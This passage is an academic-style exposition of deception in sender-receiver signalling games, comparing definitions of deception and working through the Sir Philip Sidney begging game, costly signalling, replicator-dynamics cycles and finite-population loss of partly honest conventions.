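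This example is more convincing as a case of stability than of deception. M₁ and M₂ lead to the same act, so the sender gains nothing by choosing the misleading one. Fallis and Lewis concede that selection would not make M₁ more common in S₂, and they rely on the whole arrangement being an equilibrium.

In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, Martínez (2015) challenges Godfrey-Smith with games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining information transfer. The equilibrium of the three-state game in Section 2 helps show how this can happen. By Skyrms's definition, which Martínez also uses, the shared message for S₁ and S₂ is deceptive every time, and the sender uses it in two rounds out of three. The receiver still always learns whether S₃ holds, so its acts carry 0.92 bits. It can't tell S₁ from S₂ by the message, but it does well enough without knowing.

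How far Martínez's games refute Godfrey-Smith depends on the meaning of "undermine". For Martínez, using a message in a given state undermines a convention if always using it in that state would lead the receiver to respond to every message in the same way. Fallis and Lewis think it is enough for the receiver to abandon its old response to the message in question. They point to one of Martínez's games where this would happen and conclude that the signal is non-maintaining. On either reading, stability is a poor guide to honesty once a message can carry more than one distinction, because the message can mislead about one and stay reliable about another. The ore game has only one distinction to convey, and each additional false m₀ makes the messages less reliable about it.

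### McWhirter: departures from common usage

McWhirter, in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), compares the individual sender with the population. A sender misuses a message if the true state is more probable, and some false state less probable, given the message from this sender than given the same message from an average sender. Misuse is deception if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

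If m₀ were known to come from an exploiter, the probability of an empty site would stay at 0.5. When m₀ comes from an average scout, that probability falls to 0.2. The exploiter therefore misuses m₀. Because it also gains while the hauler loses, the message is deceptive.

Suppose instead that all the scouts run the same policy, and each sends m₀ from one empty site in four. The signal is still 80% reliable, and the hauler still loses 1.32 bits when m₀ is false. But no scout departs from common usage, so by McWhirter's definition a false m₀ is no longer deceptive. This seriously limits the definition's use for artificial agents, because a developer can give every sender a copy of the same network.

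Misuse can also help the receiver. Fallis and Lewis describe a population in which M₁ changes the receiver's probabilities for S₁, S₂ and S₃ from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. One unusual sender uses M₁ in S₁ and S₂ but never in S₃. Sending M₁ in S₁ is technically misuse for this sender, even though it raises the receiver's probability for the true state and the sender is just more precise than its peers. McWhirter's requirement that the receiver be worse off is meant to exclude such cases, but it uses Skyrms's measure of benefit and is open to the same objections.

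### Sobel: lying without deceiving, and the reverse

Joel Sobel, co-author of the biased-sender model in section 2, treats lying and deception as separate matters. For Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, a message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state the sender has observed. Nothing else matters, including how the receiver interprets it. A message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive in state θ if there is a message n that leaves θ possible, and

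μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where μ gives the receiver's beliefs after each message, p is at least 0 but less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that rules θ out. In other words, m produces the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with false ones.

In the ore case, n is m₁, which would have made the hauler certain that the site was empty. After m₀, the hauler's beliefs are a mixture of that certainty, with weight 0.2, and certainty of ore, with weight 0.8, so p is 0.2 and m₀ is deceptive. The baseline is also more demanding than the prior. The hauler ends up 2.32 bits short of where m₁ would have left it, which is the 1.32 bits it lost plus the 1 bit an honest report would have given it.

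Whether m₀ is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, which a learned protocol does not specify. If a manual defined m₀ as "no ore" and the robots behaved as before, the scouts' honest messages would become lies, but the haulers would be no worse off. Sobel notes that lies also fail to deceive when receivers recognize them, as when buyers discount a seller's routine exaggeration. A true statement can deceive by inviting a false inference.

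Sobel compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, so withholding information can be deceptive by his definition. In the three-state game, the vague message would be deceptive in S₂ if the sender also had a message that would reveal S₂. Fallis and Lewis would not count it as deceptive, because they compare the receiver's beliefs with the prior. Sobel avoids using the prior because doing so can make a sender responsible for bad beliefs that no message would have changed.

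### A lie, or just "probably"?

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that "dog" means dog and the speaker sometimes lies, or that "dog" means "dog with probability 0.8, tree with probability 0.2" and the speaker has told no lies. An m₀ that is false one time in five is ambiguous in the same way.

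One argument for reading m₀ as "probably ore" is that messages in these games get their meaning from how they are used, including when there is no ore. A hauler that has adapted gives ore a probability of 0.8 after m₀, and it finds ore 80% of the time. Knowing the convention better would not change its estimate. Similarly, a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is not false just because the day stays dry. Calling m₀ a lie when there is no ore assumes that m₀ means "ore". The frequencies alone cannot justify that assumption, because they are equally compatible with m₀ meaning "no ore" and senders lying four times in five.

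Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, adds that a message is only a codeword, and that both parties care about how the whole code links states to acts. In the three-state game, one code gives each party a payoff exactly midway between its payoffs in the sender's best equilibrium and the receiver's best. This code can include a message that lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30, which is misleading by both Skyrms's standard and that of Fallis and Lewis. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the code is as fair as possible. But the code is not an equilibrium, so self-interested agents would have reason to abandon it. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* replies that a code shaped to reflect the world still differs from one shaped to control other agents' decisions.

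The best argument for calling the message a lie comes from Skyrms and Barrett, who derive a signal's meaning from situations in which sender and receiver share an interest. "Wolf" means wolf because of villagers who want to warn one another, and it would still mean that if the boy's false alarms became more common. In the ore case, the scouts that share the hauler's interest send m₀ only when there is ore, so m₀ means "ore" and the exploiter's message is false. This also explains why m₀ cannot mean "no ore". The false messages work only because of the true ones, which would work better without them. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao take a related approach in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, where a signal's content depends on the consequences that keep senders and receivers using it.

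Suppose instead that every scout is honest but has a faulty sensor, and that a reading of "ore" is right four times in five. The hauler receives equally reliable messages, but here "probably ore" is the better translation, because each scout reports its reading accurately and none profits from the errors. Adding a second charging point would remove the exploiters' motive but would not correct the honest scouts' errors. Those require better sensors, which would not stop the exploiters. Since both populations' messages are 80% reliable, we have to distinguish them by checking whether the errors occur where senders gain from them.

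This approach requires some common interest. If all scouts exploited receivers all the time, there would be no cooperative use to give a message its meaning, and Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal would not apply. But the cooperative cases can be particular rounds as well as particular senders. For example, scouts that share one policy could be honest when the charging point is free and lie when it is occupied, and m₀ would still mean "ore".

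### Choosing a definition

The right definition depends on what the analyst wants to find out, and on the information available:

| Purpose | Suitable definition | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how far a message misled a receiver, and whether learning will reinforce it | Fallis and Lewis | True state, receiver's probabilities before and after, sender's payoffs |
| Find exploiters in a mostly honest population | McWhirter | Each sender's record and the population average |
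| Predict whether more false messages would change receivers' behaviour | Godfrey-Smith | Receiver's payoffs and possible responses |
| Judge whether a sender held back something it could have conveyed | Sobel, deception | Available messages and how receivers would interpret them |
| Enforce a rule against false reports | Sobel, lying | Accepted meaning and the state the sender observed |

Skyrms's definition is the easiest to calculate. It works as a first screen when there are two states, as long as the analyst also checks whether the false message is becoming more common, but with three or more states it will flag many messages that are merely vague.

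A partly honest convention like the one in the ore case is best analyzed by taking the meaning of m₀ from the cooperative scouts, counting the messages that are false by that meaning, and using the accuracy measure to find how much each one harms the hauler. The count gives the lie rate. The hauler's payoffs then determine how many more false messages it would tolerate, which is Godfrey-Smith's question.

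## Calculating how much deception the convention can carry

A receiver does well to act on a signal for as long as its gains from true signals outweigh its losses from false ones. Suppose that, compared with ignoring the signal, responding gains the receiver G when the signal is true and loses it L when the signal is false. If a share q of signals are true, the receiver breaks even when qG = (1 − q)L, or

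q = L / (G + L)

For the hauler in section 2, G and L are equal, so it breaks even when m₀ is 50% reliable. Reliability falls that low only if every scout at an empty site lies. If the hauler lost four times as much from a wasted trip as it gained from a good one, the break-even reliability would be 80%, which corresponds to a lie rate of 25%.

The break-even point is the most deception a receiver will tolerate, but senders might lie less often than that. How often they lie depends on what they gain from lying, which depends on how often receivers respond. To find the rates of lying and responding, an analyst needs a game in which each side adjusts to the other.

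### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The biologist John Maynard Smith published such a game, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in 1991. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses a version with a parent and a child. The child, the sender, is either needy or healthy. It can stay silent or beg, but begging reduces its fitness. The parent sees only whether the child begs, then either hands over some food or keeps it.

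A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1, less the cost of any begging, and a parent that keeps the food also has a fitness of 1. The other payoffs depend on six quantities, with illustrative values in the last column:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the child is needy | 0.5 |
| a | Fitness a needy child loses if it gets no food | 0.9 |
| b | Fitness a healthy child loses if it gets no food | 0.3 |
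| d | Fitness the parent loses by giving the food away | 0.39 |
| c | Cost of begging | 0.063 |
| k | Relatedness of parent and child | 0.5 |

Because relatives share genes, each player's total payoff is its own fitness plus k times the other's. Between artificial agents, k could be the weight a developer gives to one agent's reward when calculating the other's.

A parent that gives up food loses d = 0.39. The food saves a needy child a = 0.9 and a healthy child b = 0.3, and parent and child each value the other's payoff at k = 0.5 of their own. The parent therefore gains ka − d = 0.06 by feeding a needy child and loses d − kb = 0.24 by feeding a healthy one. The child gains a − kd = 0.705 from the food if it is needy and b − kd = 0.105 if it is healthy. Both want a needy child to have the food, but only the child wants a healthy child to have it. The false signal in this game is begging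 when healthy, and the lie rate is the probability that a healthy child begs.

### Deriving the hybrid equilibrium

Full honesty can't last at these values. If only needy children begged, parents would always respond, and a healthy child that begged would lose 0.063 but get food worth 0.105, so false begging would spread. But if every healthy child begged, half of all begging would be false, and parents would lose 0.09 on average by responding. Once parents stopped, healthy children that begged would lose 0.063 and get no food, so fewer would do it, and begging would become a good sign of need again.

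The balance lies where parents gain nothing by responding more or less often, and healthy children gain nothing by begging more or less often. Take the parents first. Giving food costs d and saves the child a or b, so a parent that sees begging is indifferent when

k[qa + (1 − q)b] = d

where q is the reliability of begging. Solving for q gives

q = (d/k − b) / (a − b) = (0.78 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8

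The cost of begging does not appear, because the child has already paid it by the time the parent decides.

A healthy child that begs pays c and gets the food with probability r, the response rate. It is indifferent when r(b − kd) = c, which gives

r = c / (b − kd) = 0.063 / 0.105 = 0.6

The lie rate ℓ then follows from the reliability. Needy children always beg, and healthy ones beg with probability ℓ, so q = p / [p + (1 − p)ℓ]. Rearranging gives

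ℓ = p(1 − q) / [(1 − p)q] = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25

In the remaining cases, neither side can gain by acting differently. A needy child gains 0.6 × 0.705 − 0.063 = 0.36 by begging, so it always begs. A silent child is therefore certainly healthy, and feeding it would reduce the parent's payoff by 0.24. The averages are the same whether a quarter of healthy children always beg or each healthy child begs a quarter of the time.

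The signals carry about 0.55 bits of information about the child's state, as in section 1's example with the same lie rate. The parents' acts carry only 0.16 bits, because parents ignore two in five begging signals. Out of 1,000 encounters, parents feed 300 needy children and 75 healthy ones, while 200 needy children beg and get nothing.

Three conditions have to hold for this equilibrium to exist, provided that begging costs something:

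| Condition | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| a > d/k > b | The parent wants to feed needy children but not healthy ones | 0.9 > 0.78 > 0.3 |
| b > c + kd | A healthy child gains by begging if parents always respond | 0.3 > 0.258 |
| d > k[pa + (1 − p)b] | A parent that knows nothing about the child keeps the food | 0.39 > 0.30 |

The last condition means the required reliability must exceed the share of needy children. Otherwise the parent would respond even if every child begged.

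At this equilibrium, the parent's gains from true signals (0.8 × 0.06) equal its losses from false ones (0.2 × 0.24). The parent also bears half of what the child loses by begging, so it ends up about 0.02 worse off than if no child ever begged. Only needy children benefit, because they would otherwise get no food. A convention can therefore last even when false signals cancel out all of its benefit to receivers.

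### What changes the lie rate

It seems obvious that making a signal more expensive should discourage lying. Within the hybrid equilibrium it does not, because c appears in the formula for the response rate but not in the formulas for reliability or the lie rate:

| Cost of begging | Lie rate | Reliability | Response rate | Information in parents' acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 25% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 bits |
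| 0.042 | 25% | 80% | 40% | 0.09 bits |
| 0.063 | 25% | 80% | 60% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.084 | 25% | 80% | 80% | 0.28 bits |

Suppose the cost rises from 0.063 to 0.084. At first, lying no longer benefits healthy children, so fewer of them beg. Reliability rises above 80%, so parents gain by responding more often, which makes lying more rewarding. Lying then increases until reliability falls back to 80%, and by then parents are responding to 80% of signals instead of 60%. More of the needy children get food, but an observer who counted only false signals would see no lasting improvement.

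The lie rate depends instead on the receiver's stakes and on how often the signal would be true. If the parent lost 0.42 rather than 0.39 by giving food away, the required reliability would rise to 90% and the lie rate would fall to 11%. The response rate would also rise, to 70%, but only because the child shares in its parent's losses.

The effect of the base rate is larger. With the original payoffs, reliability stays at 80% however many children are needy, but the lie rate that produces it varies widely:

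| Share of children that are needy | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 58% |

When true signals are common, the convention can survive many false ones. From 80% upwards, the hybrid equilibrium disappears because parents do at least as well by feeding every child. Two populations with equally reliable signals can therefore differ greatly in how often they lie, so reliability alone is not enough to compare senders' honesty.

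A stable signal doesn't have to be true most of the time either, as Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) argue in *A general signalling theory*. If parents lost only 0.24 by giving food and one child in ten were needy, they would break even at a reliability of 30%. They would still respond to some signals, even though seven in ten would be false. Alarm calls could work like this, since failing to flee from a real predator is much worse than fleeing from nothing.

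The division between the two formulas also appears outside begging. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* finds it in a simplified version of Michael Spence's model, in which workers use education to signal ability. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Education level e costs an able worker e/2 and a less able worker e. If e is below 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which less able workers acquire the education with a probability equal to the share of able workers in the population, and employers treat education as meaningful with probability e. Raising e therefore makes employers more likely to trust education but doesn't change how many less able workers acquire it.

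The ore game needs two changes to have an equilibrium of this kind. First, signalling must reduce the scout's payoff, as mentioned in section 2. That change alone gives a weak result, because the scout gains 1 from the hauler's departure whether or not there is ore, so any response rate that made lying break even would also leave scouts with nothing to gain from a true signal. Second, the scout must therefore gain more from the hauler's departure when there is ore. Suppose that the scout gains 2 when the hauler leaves for ore and 1 when the hauler leaves for an empty site, that sending m₀ reduces the scout's payoff by 0.6, and that the hauler loses four times as much from a wasted trip as it gains from a good one. The lie rate is then 25%, the reliability 80% and the response rate 60%, as in the begging example.

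### The case for costly signalling

A high enough cost does eliminate lying. If begging costs 0.105, a healthy child who begs just breaks even when parents always respond, so full honesty becomes possible. Above that, a healthy child loses by begging, but a needy child still gains as long as the cost is below 0.705. Between these limits, there is an equilibrium in which all needy children beg, no healthy ones do and parents always respond, so the signals carry the full 1 bit of information.

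The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that burdens of this sort explain honesty throughout nature, which is known as the handicap principle. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to escape from predators, so only a strong male can bear one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), biologists widely accepted the principle after Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical model in 1990. Roosters provide some evidence for it. Strong ones can grow large red combs more easily than weak ones, as The New York Times (2006) explains, which gives hens a reason to trust a large comb. *Maynard Smith revisited* mentions an experiment with blue jays in which signals stayed honest only when they placed a heavy burden on the sender.

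Honesty of this kind can be worse than no communication. In the begging example, full honesty gains the parent 0.03 on average before subtracting the losses from begging. On average, the parent loses a quarter of what each begging child loses, because half of all children beg and the parent counts half of their loss. Once a child loses more than 0.12 by begging, the parent would be better off without communication. According to Quanta Magazine, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in 1997, in which the losses needed to keep signals honest left both signallers and receivers worse off than if the signal had never evolved.

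Another difficulty is that many reliable signals take few resources to produce. Begging by chicks, for example, takes little energy in most bird species that researchers have studied. The usual response, which Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give in *Honest signalling made simple*, is that what a cheat would lose prevents cheating, rather than what honest signallers lose. Some paper wasps have facial markings that indicate fighting ability and probably take very few resources to produce. These markings can still be honest because other wasps attack a weak wasp more if it has a strong wasp's markings.

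The begging formulas lead to the same conclusion, because a healthy child's decision depends on what begging costs that child. If begging cost needy children nothing and healthy ones 0.105, full honesty would be just as possible, at a much lower cost. In the hybrid equilibrium, too, the response rate depends only on the cost to the liar. Audits and penalties are therefore an attractive alternative to a fee on every message, because they penalize senders only for false ones.

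*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) separated the two kinds of cost in a laboratory experiment. In it, 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game. Senders of high or low quality wanted a prize of 1,200 forints from a receiver, who wanted to give it only to high-quality senders. In one condition, the stronger of two signals cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints, more than the prize. High-quality senders earned 100 forints by sending it and would have earned 300 by sending the weaker one. Honest senders were therefore paying a negative cost, which should lead to dishonesty under the handicap principle, but communication was highly honest. Across all nine conditions, the difference between the two types of sender affected reliability much more than the cost honest senders paid.

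Számadó, Zachar and Penn want to abandon the handicap principle completely and explain honesty by trade-offs, in which a signaller gives up one benefit to get another. Chisausky and colleagues agree that honest signals need not be costly, but maintain that costs can keep some signals honest and that only fieldwork can show how many. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides accept that signals are fully honest only if the cost of lying exceeds its benefit. That condition is more useful to designers of artificial agents than the choice of term.

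### Which outcome evolution favours

The begging game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which children never beg and parents never give, so a population may never reach the hybrid equilibrium. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argued that partly honest communication was at least as plausible an outcome as traditional high-cost signalling. Kane and Zollman then compared the two on a larger scale.

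They first generated 1,000 versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which full honesty was an equilibrium, choosing the payoffs, relatedness and share of needy children at random. They started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let the replicator dynamics run for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, very few starting points led to honesty. Honesty did best when the signal cost was close to the lowest that could sustain it.

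Next they generated 1,000 games in which the cost was too low for full honesty but the hybrid equilibrium existed. Change is slow near that equilibrium, so they ran these games for 50,000 generations. The hybrid equilibrium attracted noticeably more starting points than honesty had in the first set. It did best when the cost was low but not close to zero. The response-rate formula helps explain this: at a cost of 0.001, for example, parents would respond to only about 1% of begging, which makes the population hard to distinguish from one that has stopped communicating.

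Those two sets contained different games, so Kane and Zollman ran a more direct comparison. They gave children a choice between a high-cost signal that could support full honesty and a low-cost one that could support only the hybrid equilibrium. In the vast majority of another 1,000 random games, the population was more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium. Full honesty was more likely only when the high-cost signal was close to its minimum possible cost and the low-cost signal cost almost nothing.

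Wagner found a similar result for Spence's education model, both under the replicator dynamics and when agents switch to whichever strategy is currently best. Many starting points still led to pooling, however. Populations near a hybrid equilibrium can circle it without settling, so these studies count a population as having reached the equilibrium even if its lie rate keeps changing.

The comparison has other limits. Kane and Zollman drew every quantity uniformly between 0 and 1, subject to the conditions for each equilibrium, but the payoffs in real populations or training runs may cluster in regions where the result is different. They also left out mutation and assumed two states, two acts and a small number of signals. Little is known about how a hybrid equilibrium would work when need varies continuously.

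Experiments with learning agents provide limited evidence about the hybrid equilibrium. *Maynard Smith revisited* put pairs of Q-learning agents through 500 rounds of the Sir Philip Sidney game, with 1,000 runs at each of three settings. Most often the sender never signalled, which happened in 46% to 83% of runs depending on the setting. But the sender was thirsty either in every round of a run or in none. A signal can't carry information about something that never changes, so agents had no reason to give up payoff to send one. Testing for a hybrid equilibrium would require a state that varies from round to round and a receiver that keeps the resource unless it has evidence of need.

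### Evidence from animals and people

If some healthy chicks beg and some parents ignore begging, a researcher who expects full honesty may mistake this partial honesty for noise. Kane and Zollman suggest looking for variation both in how chicks signal and in how readily parents respond, though even that could be ambiguous. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore intense begging for up to 20 minutes before suddenly feeding the chick. This could be the partial response that the model predicts, or the parent might be waiting for the food to digest.

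Experiments with people avoid this problem because the researcher sets the payoffs. In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), Rubin, Bruner and colleagues had volunteers play a game in which the penalty for signalling was too small to align the two sides' interests. The theory predicted a partly informative convention, and the players did learn to communicate. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), concludes that partial communication can occur even when interests differ.

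According to Számadó, Samu and Takács, the study included a control condition in which the players' interests matched. Comparing the conditions shows how a conflict of interest affects communication, but it can't test the model's most distinctive prediction, that raising the cost of signalling makes receivers respond more often without changing the lie rate. To test that, an experimenter would hold the conflict constant and raise the cost in steps. People may not fit the prediction, since someone who dislikes lying might lie less often than the equilibrium rate.

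### Lying to a mixed audience

Deception can also persist because a signal reaches several receivers who want different things. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models this situation. A male frog's call attracts females, but also rival males that try to intercept them. According to The New York Times, a calling male sometimes attacks whoever approaches, which drives off these rivals but occasionally hits a potential mate. Females still do better to trust the call than to ignore it, so they keep responding. In the model, partial honesty can be stable because the sender adjusts one signal to the combined responses of its receivers.

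Suppose a scout's broadcasts reach both a partner, which travels if m₀ is at least 60% reliable, and a rival, which travels only if it is at least 80% reliable. With ore at half of all sites, a lie rate of 43% makes m₀ 70% reliable, so the partner keeps travelling and the rival stays away. The scout gains if keeping the rival away helps it more than the partner's wasted trips hurt it. Unlike in the begging game, neither receiver has to respond at random. A private channel to the partner would also remove this motive for lying, whereas one between a parent and child would change nothing.

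Rowell and colleagues also applied their model to bluffing over mates and territories. Small male green frogs sometimes deepen their croaks to sound bigger, and rivals back off from fights they would win because the croak might be genuine. The model can account for such behaviour, but this does not establish that a mixed audience causes it. Reeve told The New York Times that the model still needed detailed experimental tests.

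### Bluffing before a fight

Threats raise the same question in a setting where signals may take no effort to produce. In a game that the biologist Magnus Enquist introduced, two animals compete for a resource. Each is weak or strong and knows only its own strength. They exchange signals that take no effort, then decide whether to flee, attack, or wait and attack only if the opponent stays. In the honest convention, strong animals show A and weak ones show B. An animal that sees A flees if it is weak and attacks if it is strong.

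A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. It frightens off honest weak opponents, but strong ones attack it before it can get away. In an example where the resource is worth 100 and half of all animals are weak, two weak animals that fight each lose 15, so an honest weak animal gets 35 on average when it meets another. A bluffer gets the full 100 from the same opponent, which is 65 more. When it meets a strong opponent, it suffers an injury that an honest weak animal would have avoided by fleeing. The first bluffer in an honest population therefore does better than its honest weak rivals if the injury reduces its payoff by less than 65 and worse if the reduction is larger, so other animals' reactions to the signal can deter bluffing.

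In 2000, Szabolcs Számadó showed that bluffers and honest animals could coexist in this game. As bluffers spread, they meet fewer honest weak opponents to frighten, so bluffing gains them less. According to *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017), two groups later challenged this result. They simulated a wider range of strategies and found no stable mixture of honesty and bluffing. One group found no signalling at all when its simulations started from random or nearly random populations.

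Számadó repeated the simulations with the wider range of strategies and both versions of the payoffs. Honesty and mixed bluffing each evolved readily under some conditions, depending mostly on the range of fighting costs and other payoffs and on which strategies were present at the start. Populations that began with a few strategies, including the honest ones, were more likely to develop either outcome than populations that began with a random mixture, even though mutation could later introduce any other strategy. A mixture of honesty and bluffing may therefore be more likely when exploiters join agents that already share a convention than when all the agents start learning from random behaviour.

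## Testing whether the convention settles, cycles or collapses

The begging example has an equilibrium at a lie rate of 25% and a response rate of 60%, but this does not show whether learners will reach that point or return to it after a disturbance. To find out, an analyst has to specify how each side adjusts and then follow both rates over time.

### One cycle around the balance point

Suppose that every child either begs only when needy or always begs, and every parent either responds to all begging or never gives. The lie rate ℓ is then the share of children that always beg, and the response rate r is the share of parents that respond. Always begging makes a difference only when the child is healthy, which is half the time, and it then gains the child 0.105r − 0.063. A parent that responds gains 0.03 per encounter on average by feeding needy children and loses 0.12ℓ by feeding healthy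 ones. Under the replicator dynamics, the two rates change as follows:

dℓ/dt = 0.0525 ℓ(1 − ℓ)(r − 0.6)

dr/dt = 0.12 r(1 − r)(0.25 − ℓ)

Lying spreads whenever the response rate is above 60%, and parents respond less often whenever the lie rate is above 25%. Whether each rate rises or falls therefore depends on the level of the other, and the two are rarely steady at the same time.

In a population with a lie rate of 10% and a response rate of 60%, begging is 91% reliable, so parents that respond do better than parents that don't, and their share grows. Healthy children then gain by begging, so lying spreads. When the lie rate reaches 25%, 86% of parents respond. Healthy children still gain by begging, so lying keeps spreading, but the response rate begins to fall. The lie rate peaks at 46%, when the response rate is back at 60%. Begging is now only 69% reliable, so the response rate keeps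 falling, and healthy children no longer gain by begging. When the lie rate has fallen back to 25%, only 29% of parents respond. As lying declines further, the response rate recovers, and the population returns to its starting point.

| Lie rate | Reliability | Response rate | Information in parents' acts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 60% | 0.27 bits | More parents respond, and lying begins to spread |
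| 25%, rising | 80% | 86% | 0.33 bits | Lying still pays, but parents begin to withdraw |
| 46% | 69% | 60% | 0.08 bits | Parents keep withdrawing, and lying begins to decline |
| 25%, falling | 80% | 29% | 0.06 bits | Lying still declines, but parents begin to return |

The lie rate passes 25% twice, once while rising and once while falling. The messages are equally reliable both times, but the parents' acts carry more than five times as much information when the rate is rising as when it is falling. An analyst who looked only at the messages could not tell these two moments apart.

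Averages can mislead too. The odds of lying, ℓ/(1 − ℓ), grow at a rate proportional to r − 0.6. A full cycle brings the odds back to their starting value, so the growth and decline cancel and the response rate averages exactly 60% over the cycle. By the same argument, the lie rate averages 25%. Someone who reported only the means from a long run would find perfect agreement with the equilibrium, even though the population was never at equilibrium.

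### Closed orbits

Kane and Zollman compare this pattern to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever one player does, the other's best reply gives the first a reason to switch. They report that any mixture of these four strategies follows a closed orbit around the hybrid equilibrium, and that nearby populations containing other strategies move towards such a mixture.

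The orbit closes because the following quantity never changes:

0.03 ln ℓ + 0.09 ln(1 − ℓ) + 0.0315 ln r + 0.021 ln(1 − r)

The equations keep one quantity constant as the population's mixture of strategies changes. This quantity is highest at the balance point and falls in every direction away from it, so the population cycles around the balance point without spiralling in or out. The further from the balance point the population starts, the larger its swings, and they stay the same size as long as the equations hold.

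*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) defines two standard kinds of stability for equations of this type. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it always stays close. It is asymptotically stable if the population also converges to it. These orbits stay near the hybrid equilibrium without converging to it, so it is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, a condition some authors call neutral stability.

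Nothing draws the population toward the equilibrium, so small details of the learning process determine what happens. A little constant exploration or mutation keeps every strategy in use and turns the closed orbit into an inward spiral. Kane and Zollman mention a study by Huttegger and Zollman in which mutation made the hybrid equilibrium more important in a similar game. Updating in steps makes the orbit spiral outward, because each side keeps moving in the direction that was right when the step began. If both sides update once per unit of time in the equations above, small swings grow by about 5% each cycle, and longer steps make them grow faster.

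A small cycle in this example takes about 370 units of time, and larger cycles take longer. A test that lasted only 50 units would show one side steadily gaining, which an analyst could easily mistake for a trend.

### How a finite population loses the convention

In the replicator equations, a strategy's share can become arbitrarily small and still recover. In a real population, the smallest share above zero is one individual, and agents that learn by copying one another cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses.

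If the begging population starts with a lie rate of 1% and a response rate of 60%, the lie rate climbs as high as 77% over the cycle, and the response rate ranges from about 3% to 99.4%. With only 100 parents, a response rate of 99.4% leaves less than one parent that ignores begging. Once no parent ignores begging, lying can spread to every child. Parents then lose by responding, but they have no unresponsive parent to imitate.

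The low point of the orbit is dangerous for a different reason. Only three or four of the 100 parents respond, and a run of bad luck could remove them all. Begging would then harm children without bringing them any benefit, so children that never beg would take over. Recovery is slow because responsive parents have no advantage while nobody begs, and children that beg are worse off while nobody responds. Responsive parents have to become common by chance before begging can benefit children again.

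Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, show how to analyse the long-run behaviour of populations like these. They give each role its own population and assume that strategies spread by imitation or inheritance, with occasional mutations. Without mutation, any uniform state, in which each population has only one strategy, is permanent, whether or not it is an equilibrium. If mutations are very rare, each mutant either dies out or takes over its population before the next one appears, so the populations move from one uniform state to another. The calculation then needs to track only the uniform states. Two populations of 20 with four strategies each have about three million possible states, but only 16 uniform ones.

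A hybrid equilibrium can never be one of these resting states because it needs a mixture of strategies, but other informative equilibria can. When Veller and Hayward applied their method to a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, the population favoured the most informative equilibrium wherever several existed. Finite population size therefore threatens a convention whose balance depends on keeping honest senders, liars, believers and sceptics all in the population, but it does not threaten communication in general.

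### A contest between liars and sceptics

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, studied how long a population can stay on a closed orbit before chance ends the orbit. They used a game in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The receiver wins by ending up with the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. The sender therefore benefits from telling the truth when receivers disbelieve and from lying when they believe.

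Liars increase when more than half of receivers believe, and believers decrease when more than half of senders lie. The only equilibrium is 50% liars and 50% believers, where a report carries no information. The game therefore models how lying and belief respond to each other, but it has no honest convention to preserve. Under the replicator equations, the shares of liars and believers cycle indefinitely. For example, if both sides have the same amount at stake and the population starts with 50% liars and 10% believers, both shares swing between 10% and 90%.

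Vieira and Fontanari then simulated finite populations with equal numbers of senders and receivers. At each step, a random sender and a random receiver played the game, and each compared its payoff with that of another player in the same role. A player that had done worse might copy the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The simulations did not include mutation. With 1,000 players in each role, they stayed close to the theoretical orbit for roughly one cycle, then drifted off it until only one sender strategy and one receiver strategy remained.

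The average time this took grew in proportion to population size. When an equilibrium pulls a population back, the time to escape typically grows exponentially with population size, so a moderately large population can be safe in practice. A population on a closed orbit lacks this protection because nothing pulls it back. The begging example also has closed orbits, so its partly honest convention is likely to be similarly vulnerable if nothing reintroduces lost strategies, although none of these studies measured how long it would last.

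The replicator equations and the simulations are consistent. Over any fixed length of time, a large enough population will follow the orbit, but a population of any fixed size will leave it if the run is long enough. Since real populations have a fixed size, Vieira and Fontanari consider the fixed-population calculation more relevant to long-term predictions.

### Why the slower side won

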